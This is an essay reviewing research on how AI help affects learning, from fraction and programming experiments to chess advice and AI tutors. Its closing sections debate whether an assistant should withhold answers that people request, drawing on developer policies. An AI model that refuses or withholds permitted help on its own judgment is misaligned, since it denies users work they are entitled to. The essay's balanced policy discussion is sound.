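People who control an AI decide both when to ask for help and what to ask for. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people across three experiments, in which participants with access to GPT-5 could ask for anything, including the full solution. The researchers randomly assigned access, so the later drop in unassisted scores on fraction problems is good evidence that access did harm, at least in the second experiment, which tested everyone beforehand. The third experiment had a similar result for reading comprehension. Participants answered five questions with or without AI, then three more alone. Those who had used AI got 76% of the final three right, compared with 89% for the control group.

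This shows that free access lowered scores immediately afterwards. It is much harder to say whether people would have avoided that drop by asking only for hints. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for hints later scored 76%, against 65% for those who had mainly asked for answers, although the two groups had similar scores on the opening test. Judging by the published changes, the hint group had if anything started slightly lower, at about 71% against 76%.

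Similar opening scores don't show that two groups were alike. The 37 people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which had no AI, solved 77%, even though the two groups' opening scores were within about two points of each other. Neither group used AI, so it can hardly have caused the gap. More likely, the people who chose to do without help were more able or more determined in ways that the opening test missed. That test had only three problems, each taking one step, whereas two of the three final problems took more. It could easily have missed a similar difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

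A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Because access to the AI was random, about 12% of the control group should also have been people who would have ignored it. If they solved 89%, like those who did ignore it, the rest of the control group averaged about 75%. People who used the AI, whether for hints or answers, averaged 68%, so using it lowered their scores by about 7 points on average. If the drop was the same for everyone, then without AI those who asked for hints would have scored 83% and those who asked for answers 72%, which is the same gap of 11 points. The figures are therefore compatible with hints doing as much harm as answers, but equally compatible with hints doing none.

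The hidden difference may be motivation. Liu and colleagues paid people the same however many problems they solved, and let them skip any problem. Those who had asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints. The researchers suggest that getting quick answers may have made people less persistent. But someone who wants to finish a paid survey quickly also has good reason both to ask for answers and to skip problems.

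Researchers can't correct for such differences by assuming that people who ask for more help are weaker. That was true in Wu and colleagues' first experiment, but *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) found that among 52,000 players on an online chess platform, stronger players asked for AI feedback more often.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) looked more closely at what people ask for. It gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67% (p = 0.01), according to a summary by Anthropic,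 the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
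| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

The scores were not consistently related to how much the assistant revealed. The two people at the top of the table received finished code, as did the four who scored 39%. People in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the average for programmers who had no AI. If the patterns caused the scores, a designer might do better to prompt users to ask for an explanation of the code than to withhold it.

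But no row contains more than seven people, and the programmers chose their own patterns. Someone who grasps a new library quickly can ask about concepts and fix their own errors, while someone who is lost may keep asking the assistant to fix them. The programmers were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so their choices may also reflect how much they cared about learning. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same objection to this study and Liu and colleagues', which both randomised access to the AI but let people decide how to use it.

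What people ask for can also change within a single session. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026) studied 112 German students aged 14 and 15 who used a general-purpose chatbot to prepare for a mathematics test. As the session went on, their requests shifted from concepts and methods towards answers and checking. Before starting, the students had said what kinds of help they wanted, but their requests matched these intentions 32.9% of the time, barely above the 32.4% expected by chance.

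Once the researchers had taken earlier scores into account, the overall mix of requests did not help predict test scores, but the direction in which it changed did. Students whose requests moved towards understanding scored higher than those whose requests moved towards answers. This is another correlation, since students who follow the material well may find it easier to ask deeper questions, but it is a further reason not to judge people's use of AI by simple totals.

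One way to leave people in control is to teach them to ask for help better. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a tool that coaches learners in how to ask an AI for help while they solve problems. Learners' knowledge retention scores rose by 1.9 on average, compared with 0.3 for a baseline version (p = 0.006). One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in all the code and pasted back the response.

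### Making students read first

Designers can also limit when students can use the AI. Knowledge at Wharton suggests limiting the number of requests, or making students wait 30 seconds for a hint so that they try the problem first. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a longer delay with 334 university students in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook before a multiple-choice test, which they took without the text or the AI. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading.

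The researchers had registered a prediction that the delay would help, because students would understand the text better before asking about it, but the delay had the opposite effect.

| | Tutor from the start | Tutor after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Test score compared with text only (standard deviations) | +0.34 | +0.13 |
| Minutes of reading before the first message | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| Messages sent | 6.1 | 7.0 |

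Students who had the tutor from the start did significantly better than those with only the text, while students who had to wait for it did not. The gap between the two tutor groups was 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.066). This doesn't establish that the delay did harm, but it makes a benefit from waiting very unlikely in this setting.

Students with free access read for nearly six minutes before using the tutor, then asked more questions as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of messages as soon as the tutor appeared. Fischer and colleagues suggest that questions had piled up during the enforced reading and that the burst disrupted learning, whereas students with free access could clear up confusion as it arose. A simpler possible explanation is that the students who waited had ten minutes less with a useful tutor, although they sent at least as many messages. Students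 thought it best to read for 15 to 17 minutes before turning to the tutor, which is even longer than the delay that failed to help.

The tutor and the text stayed the same, so this trial isolates the effect of timing better than the chess trial does. It also shows that free access need not reduce learning. The results may differ because the chess button completed the task students were there to practise, whereas the reading tutor had no exercises to solve for them, and they still had to understand and remember what it told them. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates studying an unfamiliar topic also learned more with AI than without it.

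The length of the trials may also matter. The chess students went from about five requests a game to 11 over 12 weeks, while the Berlin students had the tutor for at most 25 minutes, so they had little time to form a habit of asking too soon. The Berlin students were also tested straight afterwards, which could not show whether those who read alone for longer remembered more a week later.

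## Which learners need more help and which need less

The hint "check your denominators" is useless to a student who has never subtracted fractions, but it may be enough for someone who learned the method last month and has half forgotten it. Full explanations may therefore be better for some learners and hints for others.

Researchers who build tutoring software call the choice between giving and withholding help the *assistance dilemma*, a term that Koedinger and Aleven introduced in 2007. According to *Assistance dilemma*, a short page from LearnLab, an American research centre on learning, students who get too little help flounder and waste time, while those who get too much may lose interest or form no lasting memory of what they read.

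### Where the peak lies

If both of these costs are real, learning should rise as help increases from nothing, reach a peak, and then fall. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, call this an inverted-U curve and describe it with a formula:

*L* = [*P* × *Sb* + (1 − *P*) × *Fb*] / [*P* × *Sc* + (1 − *P*) × *Fc*].

*P* is the chance that a student succeeds at a practice problem. *Sb* and *Fb* are how much a success and a failure add to later skill, and *Sc* and *Fc* are the resources each uses, usually time. *L* is then the amount learned per minute. More help raises *P*, but it may lower *Sb*, because students who have been told most of the answer learn less from getting it right.

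The numbers in this example are invented. A failed attempt takes two minutes and adds 1 unit of skill. A successful one takes one minute and adds 10 units if the student had no help, 7 after a hint, and 3 after a full solution. The table shows the units of skill gained per minute, with the chance of success in brackets.

| | No help | Hint | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete beginner | 0.7 (5%) | 1.2 (20%) | 3.0 (100%) |
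| Student with some practice | 1.6 (20%) | 4.0 (70%) | 3.0 (100%) |
| Nearly fluent student | 6.8 (80%) | 6.4 (95%) | 3.0 (100%) |

The beginner learns fastest from the full solution, the student with some practice from the hint, and the nearly fluent student from no help. The three learners differ only in their chances of success. Kirschner and colleagues would probably argue that a full solution teaches a beginner more than 3 units, which would strengthen the case for it.

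To find the real peak, researchers would have to measure what students know beforehand, how often they succeed with each amount of help, how long they take, and how much each success or failure improves their score on a later unassisted test. They would also need to test at least three amounts of help, because comparing two can't show whether something in between is better than both. Wu and colleagues compared three amounts (no positions, one and three), and the middle one gave, if anything, the worst results. That is the opposite of an inverted U, though the results were uncertain and the positions were random.

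Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model of this kind only for the time between practice sessions, but they hoped to extend it to other kinds of help. The formula predicts little by itself, because anyone who chooses the benefits and drawbacks after seeing the results could make it fit almost any curve.

### When extra support gets in the way

The best evidence that the ideal amount of help depends on the learner is the *expertise reversal effect*, in which support that helps novices holds back people who know more. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment in which people read extracts from Shakespeare with or without a modern translation and notes after each line. Novices learned more with the notes, while Shakespeare experts did better without them. The usual explanation again involves working memory.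 The notes save novices from searching for the meaning, but experts already know it and waste effort comparing the notes with what they know.

Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With high support rather than low support, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations worse. This reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools.

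These effects are large compared with those in most of the AI experiments, such as the Socratic tutor's advantage of 0.24 over explanations. But they could easily cancel out. In a class with equal numbers of novices and experts, high support would raise the average by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

In this research, an "expert" can be someone who knows only a little more than a novice. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) tested 93 students learning statistics. The researchers made some of them "experts" by adding examples and illustrations to their introductory text. This reversed the effect of later explanations on how well students applied what they had learned to new problems, but not on how much they remembered. If a better text can turn a novice into an expert, the level of help a tutor sets at the start of a lesson may no longer be right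 by the end.

Not every study finds a reversal. McLaren, van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the assistance dilemma*, compared four kinds of teaching material and found that worked examples took students the least time and effort. To their surprise, they found no sign that students with more prior knowledge benefited from different material than students with less.

### Steps or solutions for eighth-graders

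The studies in the meta-analysis varied many kinds of support, so we can't learn much from them about hints and full explanations in particular. Razzaq and Heffernan's 2009 experiment, *To Tutor or Not to Tutor*, came closer to comparing the two. They used ASSISTments, a website where Massachusetts students practised for the state mathematics test. People had written all its help in advance, so the comparison wasn't affected by a language model making more mistakes in one kind of help than in the other.

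In four eighth-grade classes, 88 students worked on two topics for 20 minutes each. On one topic, when students got a problem wrong or asked for help, the website broke the problem into smaller questions. They had to answer each question before going on, and could ask for hints. On the other topic, they saw a full solution and only had to read it. The topic paired with each kind of help varied by class. Students took the same short test before and after each topic.

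Students who saw solutions worked faster, getting through an average of 16.6 problems on turning word problems into algebra, compared with 11.6 for students who worked through the steps. Razzaq and Heffernan then split the students by their scores on a practice state test. The stronger students learned more from solutions, while the weaker ones learned slightly more from steps.

This looks like the opposite of the expertise reversal effect, because the weaker students did better when the website withheld the answer. But the steps gave them support that the solutions did not, such as feedback on every answer and hints when they got stuck. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that having to respond also kept weaker students' attention, while stronger students knew enough to learn from reading. A weak student may therefore need more support but less of the answer, so a single scale from little help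 to much help can't describe what they need.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The analysis covered only 54 students, because Razzaq and Heffernan left out those who had got every question right on an opening test, and the difference between stronger and weaker students could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.17). They report a much clearer difference on one hard problem about a marathon runner's speed (p = 0.006). But they singled out this problem after seeing the results, and their reported test statistic (*F* = 0.460) would give a p-value of about 0.5. A p-value of 0.006 would need an *F* of about 8, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint. An earlier study of theirs provides slightly better support, as it found the same pattern when students did equal numbers of problems.

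### Skill, motivation and self-knowledge

The AI experiments have mixed results. In Poulidis and colleagues' chess study, a warning came closer to matching the benefit of being shown the best move for expert players than for less experienced ones. We would expect this if limited help suits people who can complete the reasoning themselves, since a warning does little to help a player who can't find the move. Even so, the experts gained more on the turn in question from being shown the move than from a warning.

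In Wu and colleagues' study, weaker puzzle solvers seemed to do worse afterwards if they had been able to see three positions. This suggests that the people who most need help may also be the most likely to misuse it.

Some people may dislike thinking hard. Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking *need for cognition*. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions in their experiment on meals, and compared how often people with high and low scores chose correctly when the AI was wrong.

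| | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: ingredient to remove | 9% | 26% |
| High need for cognition: full task | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: full task | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing benefited people with a high need for cognition more. Both groups became much better at spotting the ingredient to remove, but only the high group improved significantly on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. Its gain of 9 points on that task and the other group's gain of 3 differ by only about 1.5 standard errors on a rough calculation, so the experiment is weak evidence that the groups responded differently.

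The groups with high and low need for cognition also differed in skill. With simple explanations, the high group chose the right ingredient to remove on 66% of all questions and the low group on 45%. Yet the low group was less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice on the full task (22%, against 39% for the high group), because they mostly made other mistakes. Poor performance with an AI is therefore not always due to overreliance.

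Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments are firmer evidence that motivation matters. People who enjoy thinking hard had a clear advantage when they were given only an explanation, but not when they were given feedback on their own answer. Giving an explanation without a recommendation may therefore widen the gap between keen and reluctant learners.

Asher and colleagues worried that Socratic tutoring would frustrate people with little background knowledge, so their analysis allowed its effect to vary with initial scores. But their experiment was not well suited to comparing strong and weak learners, because it admitted only people who had failed a similar problem. Its modest result in favour of questioning therefore applies to people who were all more or less novices at the task. This seems to conflict with the view that novices need to see the solution, although the tutor did explain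 the equation to anyone who remained stuck.

Weak performers can also use too little help. In He and colleagues' experiment with logic questions, people who did badly but overestimated their scores relied on the AI less than others and so missed good advice. Highlighting the AI's reasons didn't correct this. A tutorial that showed people the right answers and explained why their own were wrong gave them a more accurate view of their ability. Those who had overestimated themselves then tended to use the advice more appropriately, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underestimated themselves used it less appropriately, perhaps because learning that they were better than they thought made them too sceptical of the AI.

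A weak learner may ask for answers too soon or ignore help, depending partly on whether they know they are weak. Offering only hints solves neither problem, because learners who want answers will keep asking until the hints add up to one, and learners who ignore help won't read the hints.

Struggling students may need something other than more information. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) cites research in which adding human tutors to tutoring software helped lower-performing students more than higher-performing ones. The paper suggests that stronger students can already use the software well, while weaker ones may need encouragement or help with concepts that it doesn't provide.

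Tailoring explanations is harder still when people are making decisions rather than learning. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people AI advice alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: the most important features, similar examples, or both. None improved reliance compared with advice alone, and explanations with examples increased reliance on wrong advice, though they seemed to make the AI easier to understand. The effects varied with people's performance and the task's complexity, so Casolin and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to the user. That may be right, but choosing the best explanation for each person is difficult when no kind has yet been shown to help people on average.

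### Letting the system choose

The oldest way to adjust help is *fading*, or gradually removing it as the learner improves. A tutor might show the full working for 5/6 − 1/3, leave out the final subtraction on the next problem, leave out the conversion to a common denominator as well on the one after that, and then give only the problem. The student starts with the kind of help Kirschner and colleagues recommend for beginners and ends with what Bjork recommends for people who know enough to struggle productively.

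The simplest form of fading removes the same steps for every student at the same time. Adaptive fading removes a step for a student only when that student seems to have mastered it. Pavlik and Koedinger cite a 2008 study of worked examples by Salden, Renkl, Aleven and others as showing that students benefit from adaptive fading.

Adaptive fading depends on a good estimate of what each student can do, which is harder to get when the student has had help. If a chatbot says "use 6 as the common denominator" and the student then writes 1/2, the student may understand fractions or may only be able to subtract. If the system counts this as a full success, it will remove help too early. If it ignores every assisted answer, its estimate will improve slowly unless it sometimes sets a problem without help.

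Razzaq and Heffernan propose choosing the type of help based on the problem's difficulty as well as the student's ability. Stronger students always get solutions, while weaker students get steps on hard problems and either kind of help on easy ones. This rule is easy to apply, but they derived it from the small experiment described above.

A computer can also learn such a rule from data. Buçinca and colleagues tried this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In offline reinforcement learning, a program uses records of past interactions to learn which actions lead to the best results, instead of experimenting on new users. Their program chose between four kinds of assistance for each decision, based on factors including the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. They could train it to promote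 either accurate decisions or learning.

Suppose the records show that people with a high need for cognition remember more after an explanation alone, while others do better when they also get a recommendation. The program would learn to give each group what suits it, without anyone writing that rule. But it would need a lot of data. Even two levels of need for cognition, two levels of AI confidence and four kinds of assistance make 16 combinations to compare. A designer must also decide how to weigh right answers now against skill later, because the program optimizes only for the goal it is given.

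Narayanan and colleagues' chess assistant adapts the content of its advice, not the amount. It always reveals one move, but the move depends on who is playing. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games by players of widely different strengths. Given a position and a player's rating, the model predicts which moves such a player is likely to make and how often they will go on to win. For each possible move *a* in a position *s*, the assistant then calculates

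gain = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*V*(*s*) is the expected result if the player continues from position *s* unaided, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected result if they make move *a* and then continue unaided. The gain from a move is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). Suppose a player would win 45% of the time from some position. A brilliant sacrifice has a gain of −11 points if the player can't follow it up well and would win only 34% of the time. A simpler move that wins 50% of the time has a gain of +5, so the assistant recommends it. The assistant can also stay silent unless the gain exceeds a set threshold.

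In simulated games, advice adapted to the player had a smaller advantage over a strong chess program's advice when the player was stronger. After a single recommendation, players rated 800 (fairly weak) won over 2% more often with the adapted move than with the program's move. For players rated 2400 (very strong), the difference was about 0.3%. The adapted advice also worked best when it was rare. For the strongest players, the chess program's moves were better once the assistant chose more than about 5% of the moves, because a player who gets frequent help no longer plays like the person the model predicts.

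The trial with real people was a favourable test of the adapted moves, because Narayanan and colleagues picked positions in which their model predicted the adapted move would do at least 20 percentage points better than the chess program's. They also made the recommended move for the players, who then finished the game alone. The adapted moves worked significantly better for players rated below 2000 (p < 0.001), and the advantage was over 35 percentage points among the weakest players. They made no difference for players rated above 2000, although the model had predicted they would, so it seems to have underestimated how well strong players would handle difficult positions.

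Nobody tested whether these players improved. Narayanan and colleagues warn that their method could hold back long-term skill because it steers people away from positions they might need to learn to play. For example, a sacrifice that a weak player can't yet follow up is a bad move to recommend in a tournament but could be worth practising with a coach.

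## When an AI assistant should hold back an answer

Experiments can show which advice helps a chess player win the next game and which helps the player improve, but not which of these goals the player should prefer. General-purpose assistants run into this problem constantly, because people use them for homework, paid work and idle questions, and often word their requests the same way. People who agree that hints teach more than answers could still disagree about whether an assistant that could answer in full should ever give less than a person asked for.

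### Results and lessons

The argument for answering in full is that adults choose their own goals. Someone who asks an AI for 5/6 − 1/3 may be working out how much flour is left in a bag, and a question about denominators would not help. Most requests are probably like this. Turning them into lessons wastes people's time and imposes a view of what they ought to learn.

Students often feel the same way about coursework. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Relying on LLMs*, interviewed 16 computer science students and reviewed their recent chats with them. Seven did not want an assistant to withhold complete essays or reports, because they had come for finished text. Across essays, quizzes and programming projects, six of the 16 said they would switch to another model or stop using AI if it held back. The group was small and the students were only saying what they would do, but their claims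 are easy to believe because they can easily open an unrestricted chatbot instead.

Withholding an answer may not work if students can get it from another tool in a different browser tab, but that doesn't make withholding wrong, and it matters less in a supervised classroom. The argument that adults should be free to choose also has limits in education. Schoolchildren don't set their own curriculum, and university students who enrol in a course have accepted some of its aims. Lin and colleagues interviewed six instructors, five of whom strongly opposed students submitting AI-generated writing.

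### Choices people regret

People also choose help that they know is bad for them, as the chess students did when they pressed the button more and more often. Two of Lin and colleagues' students said that getting the reasoning and the answer together made them less willing to attempt quiz problems. But both opposed any restriction on answers, as did everyone else who discussed quizzes.

Liu and colleagues think that developers make this worse by optimising assistants for instant, complete responses. They imagine a student who keeps bringing coding problems to a mentor. A good mentor eventually notices that the student is only learning to ask and stops supplying solutions, but an assistant built for immediate helpfulness keeps supplying them. Liu and colleagues suggest that relying on AI then leads to more reliance, because once AI has finished a task in seconds, doing the next one unaided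 seems slower and harder than before. People who rarely work alone also never find out what they are capable of.

These mechanisms are conjectures. The evidence that AI access makes people give up sooner is the share of final problems they skipped. In the first fractions experiment, people who had practised with AI skipped 20% and the control group skipped 11%, though the AI group may have been weaker to begin with. In the second, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the reading experiment, they were 8% and 1%.

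A defender of full answers can argue that these participants never said they wanted to get better at fractions, so a lower score on three more problems may not have mattered to them. A loss of persistence is harder to dismiss, because people who ask for an answer aren't agreeing to become less persistent. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect may not have lasted until the next day.

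The chess students' regret is a good reason to let people choose in advance to block their own access to answers, but it doesn't justify overruling them. Letting people make that choice respects their wishes as much as answering does. It is harder to decide what to do for someone who might benefit from a hint but has never asked for one.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a description of the character it wants them to have. In this document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should not foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection" is acceptable. Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if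 Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what people "really" want, tell Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and say that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of its five core values is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This seems to favor teaching, but a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets a limit. The model may point out things a user would care about on reflection, such as the likelihood of regretting an angry email, but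 it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT could tell a student that trying the problem first would teach them more, but should give the answer if the student still wants it.

The two policies are close, though Anthropic gives its model a little more room to act on an inference about what the user wants. Suppose a student said last month that they wanted to get better at proofs, and now, at midnight before a deadline, asks for a finished one. Under Anthropic's test, the earlier wish could justify giving a hint. OpenAI's passage would favour giving a reminder and then the proof. I doubt that asking what the student would want on reflection settles the matter, since they might reasonably choose either to practise or to get some sleep.

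Both companies treat most of this as a default that others can change. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does and stop users from lifting the restrictions, so a school could offer a tutor that gives only hints. OpenAI explained in an earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that it made as many instructions as possible easy to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". These documents describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's actual behaviour may not always match them.

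### Modes that the student turns on

ChatGPT's study mode, Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning all date from 2025, and users of the ordinary apps choose whether to turn them on. ChatGPT's study mode guides the student with questions and hints, adjusts to what they already know, and checks their understanding. Claude's learning mode is also Socratic and typically begins by asking how the student would approach the problem. Guided Learning breaks a topic into steps, asks questions, and adds diagrams and quizzes.

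The companies launched these modes without publishing trials of what students could do on their own afterwards. Lin and colleagues are uncertain how well study mode works in practice, because students can switch back to the standard mode and often do. The closest evidence for Google's version is the British trial of LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. But human tutors checked every message in that trial, and the students had not chosen the AI tutor from a menu.

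Optional modes fit the argument from autonomy. They are less useful to people who know they will be tempted to turn them off, because that takes only one click. Letting students lock study mode until after an exam would protect them better and still leave the choice to them.

### Leaked answers and ignored hints

An instruction to withhold answers conflicts with the model's training to do what people ask. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chat from a self-study platform for science and engineering students. The chatbot gave hints until the student demanded the answer, and then revealed it.

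One chat can't show how often this happens, but Neagu and colleagues also rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how far it guided the student instead of telling them. The chatbot on that platform averaged 2.9, and a tutor for English writing with similar instructions averaged 2.4, so both must often have done something other than hint.

It is hard to stop an AI tutor from leaking the answer. Leaving the solution out of its instructions removes a safeguard against mistakes, and doesn't help when the model can work out 5/6 − 1/3 itself. A second program could block any reply containing "1/2", but it would have more trouble recognising a hint that gives away everything except the final answer. Asher and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having their tutor explain the equation after six unsuccessful replies. Students had less reason to press for the answer because they could get it by trying.

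An AI tutor that never reveals the answer may still fail because students ignore it. Developers often judge tutors on benchmarks, here meaning collections of tutoring chats with a standard for good replies. These standards generally reward tutors that withhold the answer, ask guiding questions and keep hints small. Neagu and colleagues compared four such benchmarks with chats from five chatbots that real students had used, over 9,000 chats in all. They had GPT-5-mini score each turn for the tutor's guidance and the student's *uptake*, or how far the student went along with that guidance. An uptake of 1 means the student answers the tutor's questions and tries the steps it suggests, and −1 means the student ignores them and steers the chat elsewhere.

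| Source of the chats | Average guidance (1 to 5) | Average uptake (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three chatbots instructed to guide students | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two chatbots with no such instruction | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

Among the real chatbots, the highest uptake was 0.68, in a collection its makers had filtered to show effective use. The other two chatbots instructed to guide students scored 0.36 and 0.30. In two of the benchmarks, language models played all the students, and simulated students have no deadlines and can't switch to another tab. But simulation isn't the whole explanation, because real students working with human tutors had an average uptake of 0.76. Neagu and colleagues point out that people can ignore a chatbot's question without consequence, whereas ignoring a person's feels rude.

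They also found that students went along with more guidance only slightly more often. They call the link negligible, which seems to understate it for the chatbots instructed to guide, where the correlation was 0.35 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Part of that figure may reflect differences between the three platforms, since the correlations within each platform ranged from 0.09 to 0.33.

Low uptake isn't necessarily bad for learning. Students score low on uptake when they ignore the tutor's question to ask a better one, but also when they have been stuck for hours and need the answer to move on. Neagu and colleagues didn't measure learning, so we can't tell from their results which kind of student was more common. Their results do show that a tutor can do well on these benchmarks without anyone knowing how it would respond to a student who doesn't want to be taught.

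### Three defaults

The simplest default is to answer unless the person asks to be taught. This is predictable and suits the many people who only want a result. It fails people who would have liked to work the problem out but didn't think to say so, because they lose that chance once they see the answer. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably fix this, since people in the nutrition experiments learned hardly more from a recommendation with an explanation than from a recommendation alone.

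An assistant could instead ask which kind of help the person wants. This takes a few seconds and lets the person decide, as they should, but people would soon start dismissing the question if it came before every reply. Asking once at the start isn't enough either. The German students who stated their intentions before preparing for a mathematics test then made requests that matched those intentions barely more often than chance.

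An assistant can avoid interrupting the user by inferring what they want from context, but much of that context lies outside the chat. The same student could type the same question whether or not a deadline is close. Of the five students who told Lin and colleagues that they used AI to solve quizzes, four copied the answers when a deadline was close, but all five preferred to understand the reasoning when they had time. One studied the answers only if the quiz was linked to an exam.

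Unless a person has said something to suggest that they want to learn, inferring that wish is much more reasonable for a tutoring product than for a general assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 questions to a general assistant come from people who would rather have a hint. If the assistant recognises 80% of them and misjudges 10% of everyone else, it gives 40 welcome hints and 95 unwelcome ones. On a homework site where half the questions come from people who want to learn, the same assistant would give 400 welcome hints and 50 unwelcome ones per 1,000 questions.

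The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people can undo them. Someone who gets an unwanted hint can get the answer in the next message if the assistant makes clear that it is holding back and will answer on request. Otherwise, the person may think a hint is the best it can do. Some people who would have learned more by trying will be tempted to ask for the answer. But a company that withholds it more firmly risks losing users, since participants in the experiment with meal photographs gave cognitive forcing slightly lower ratings.
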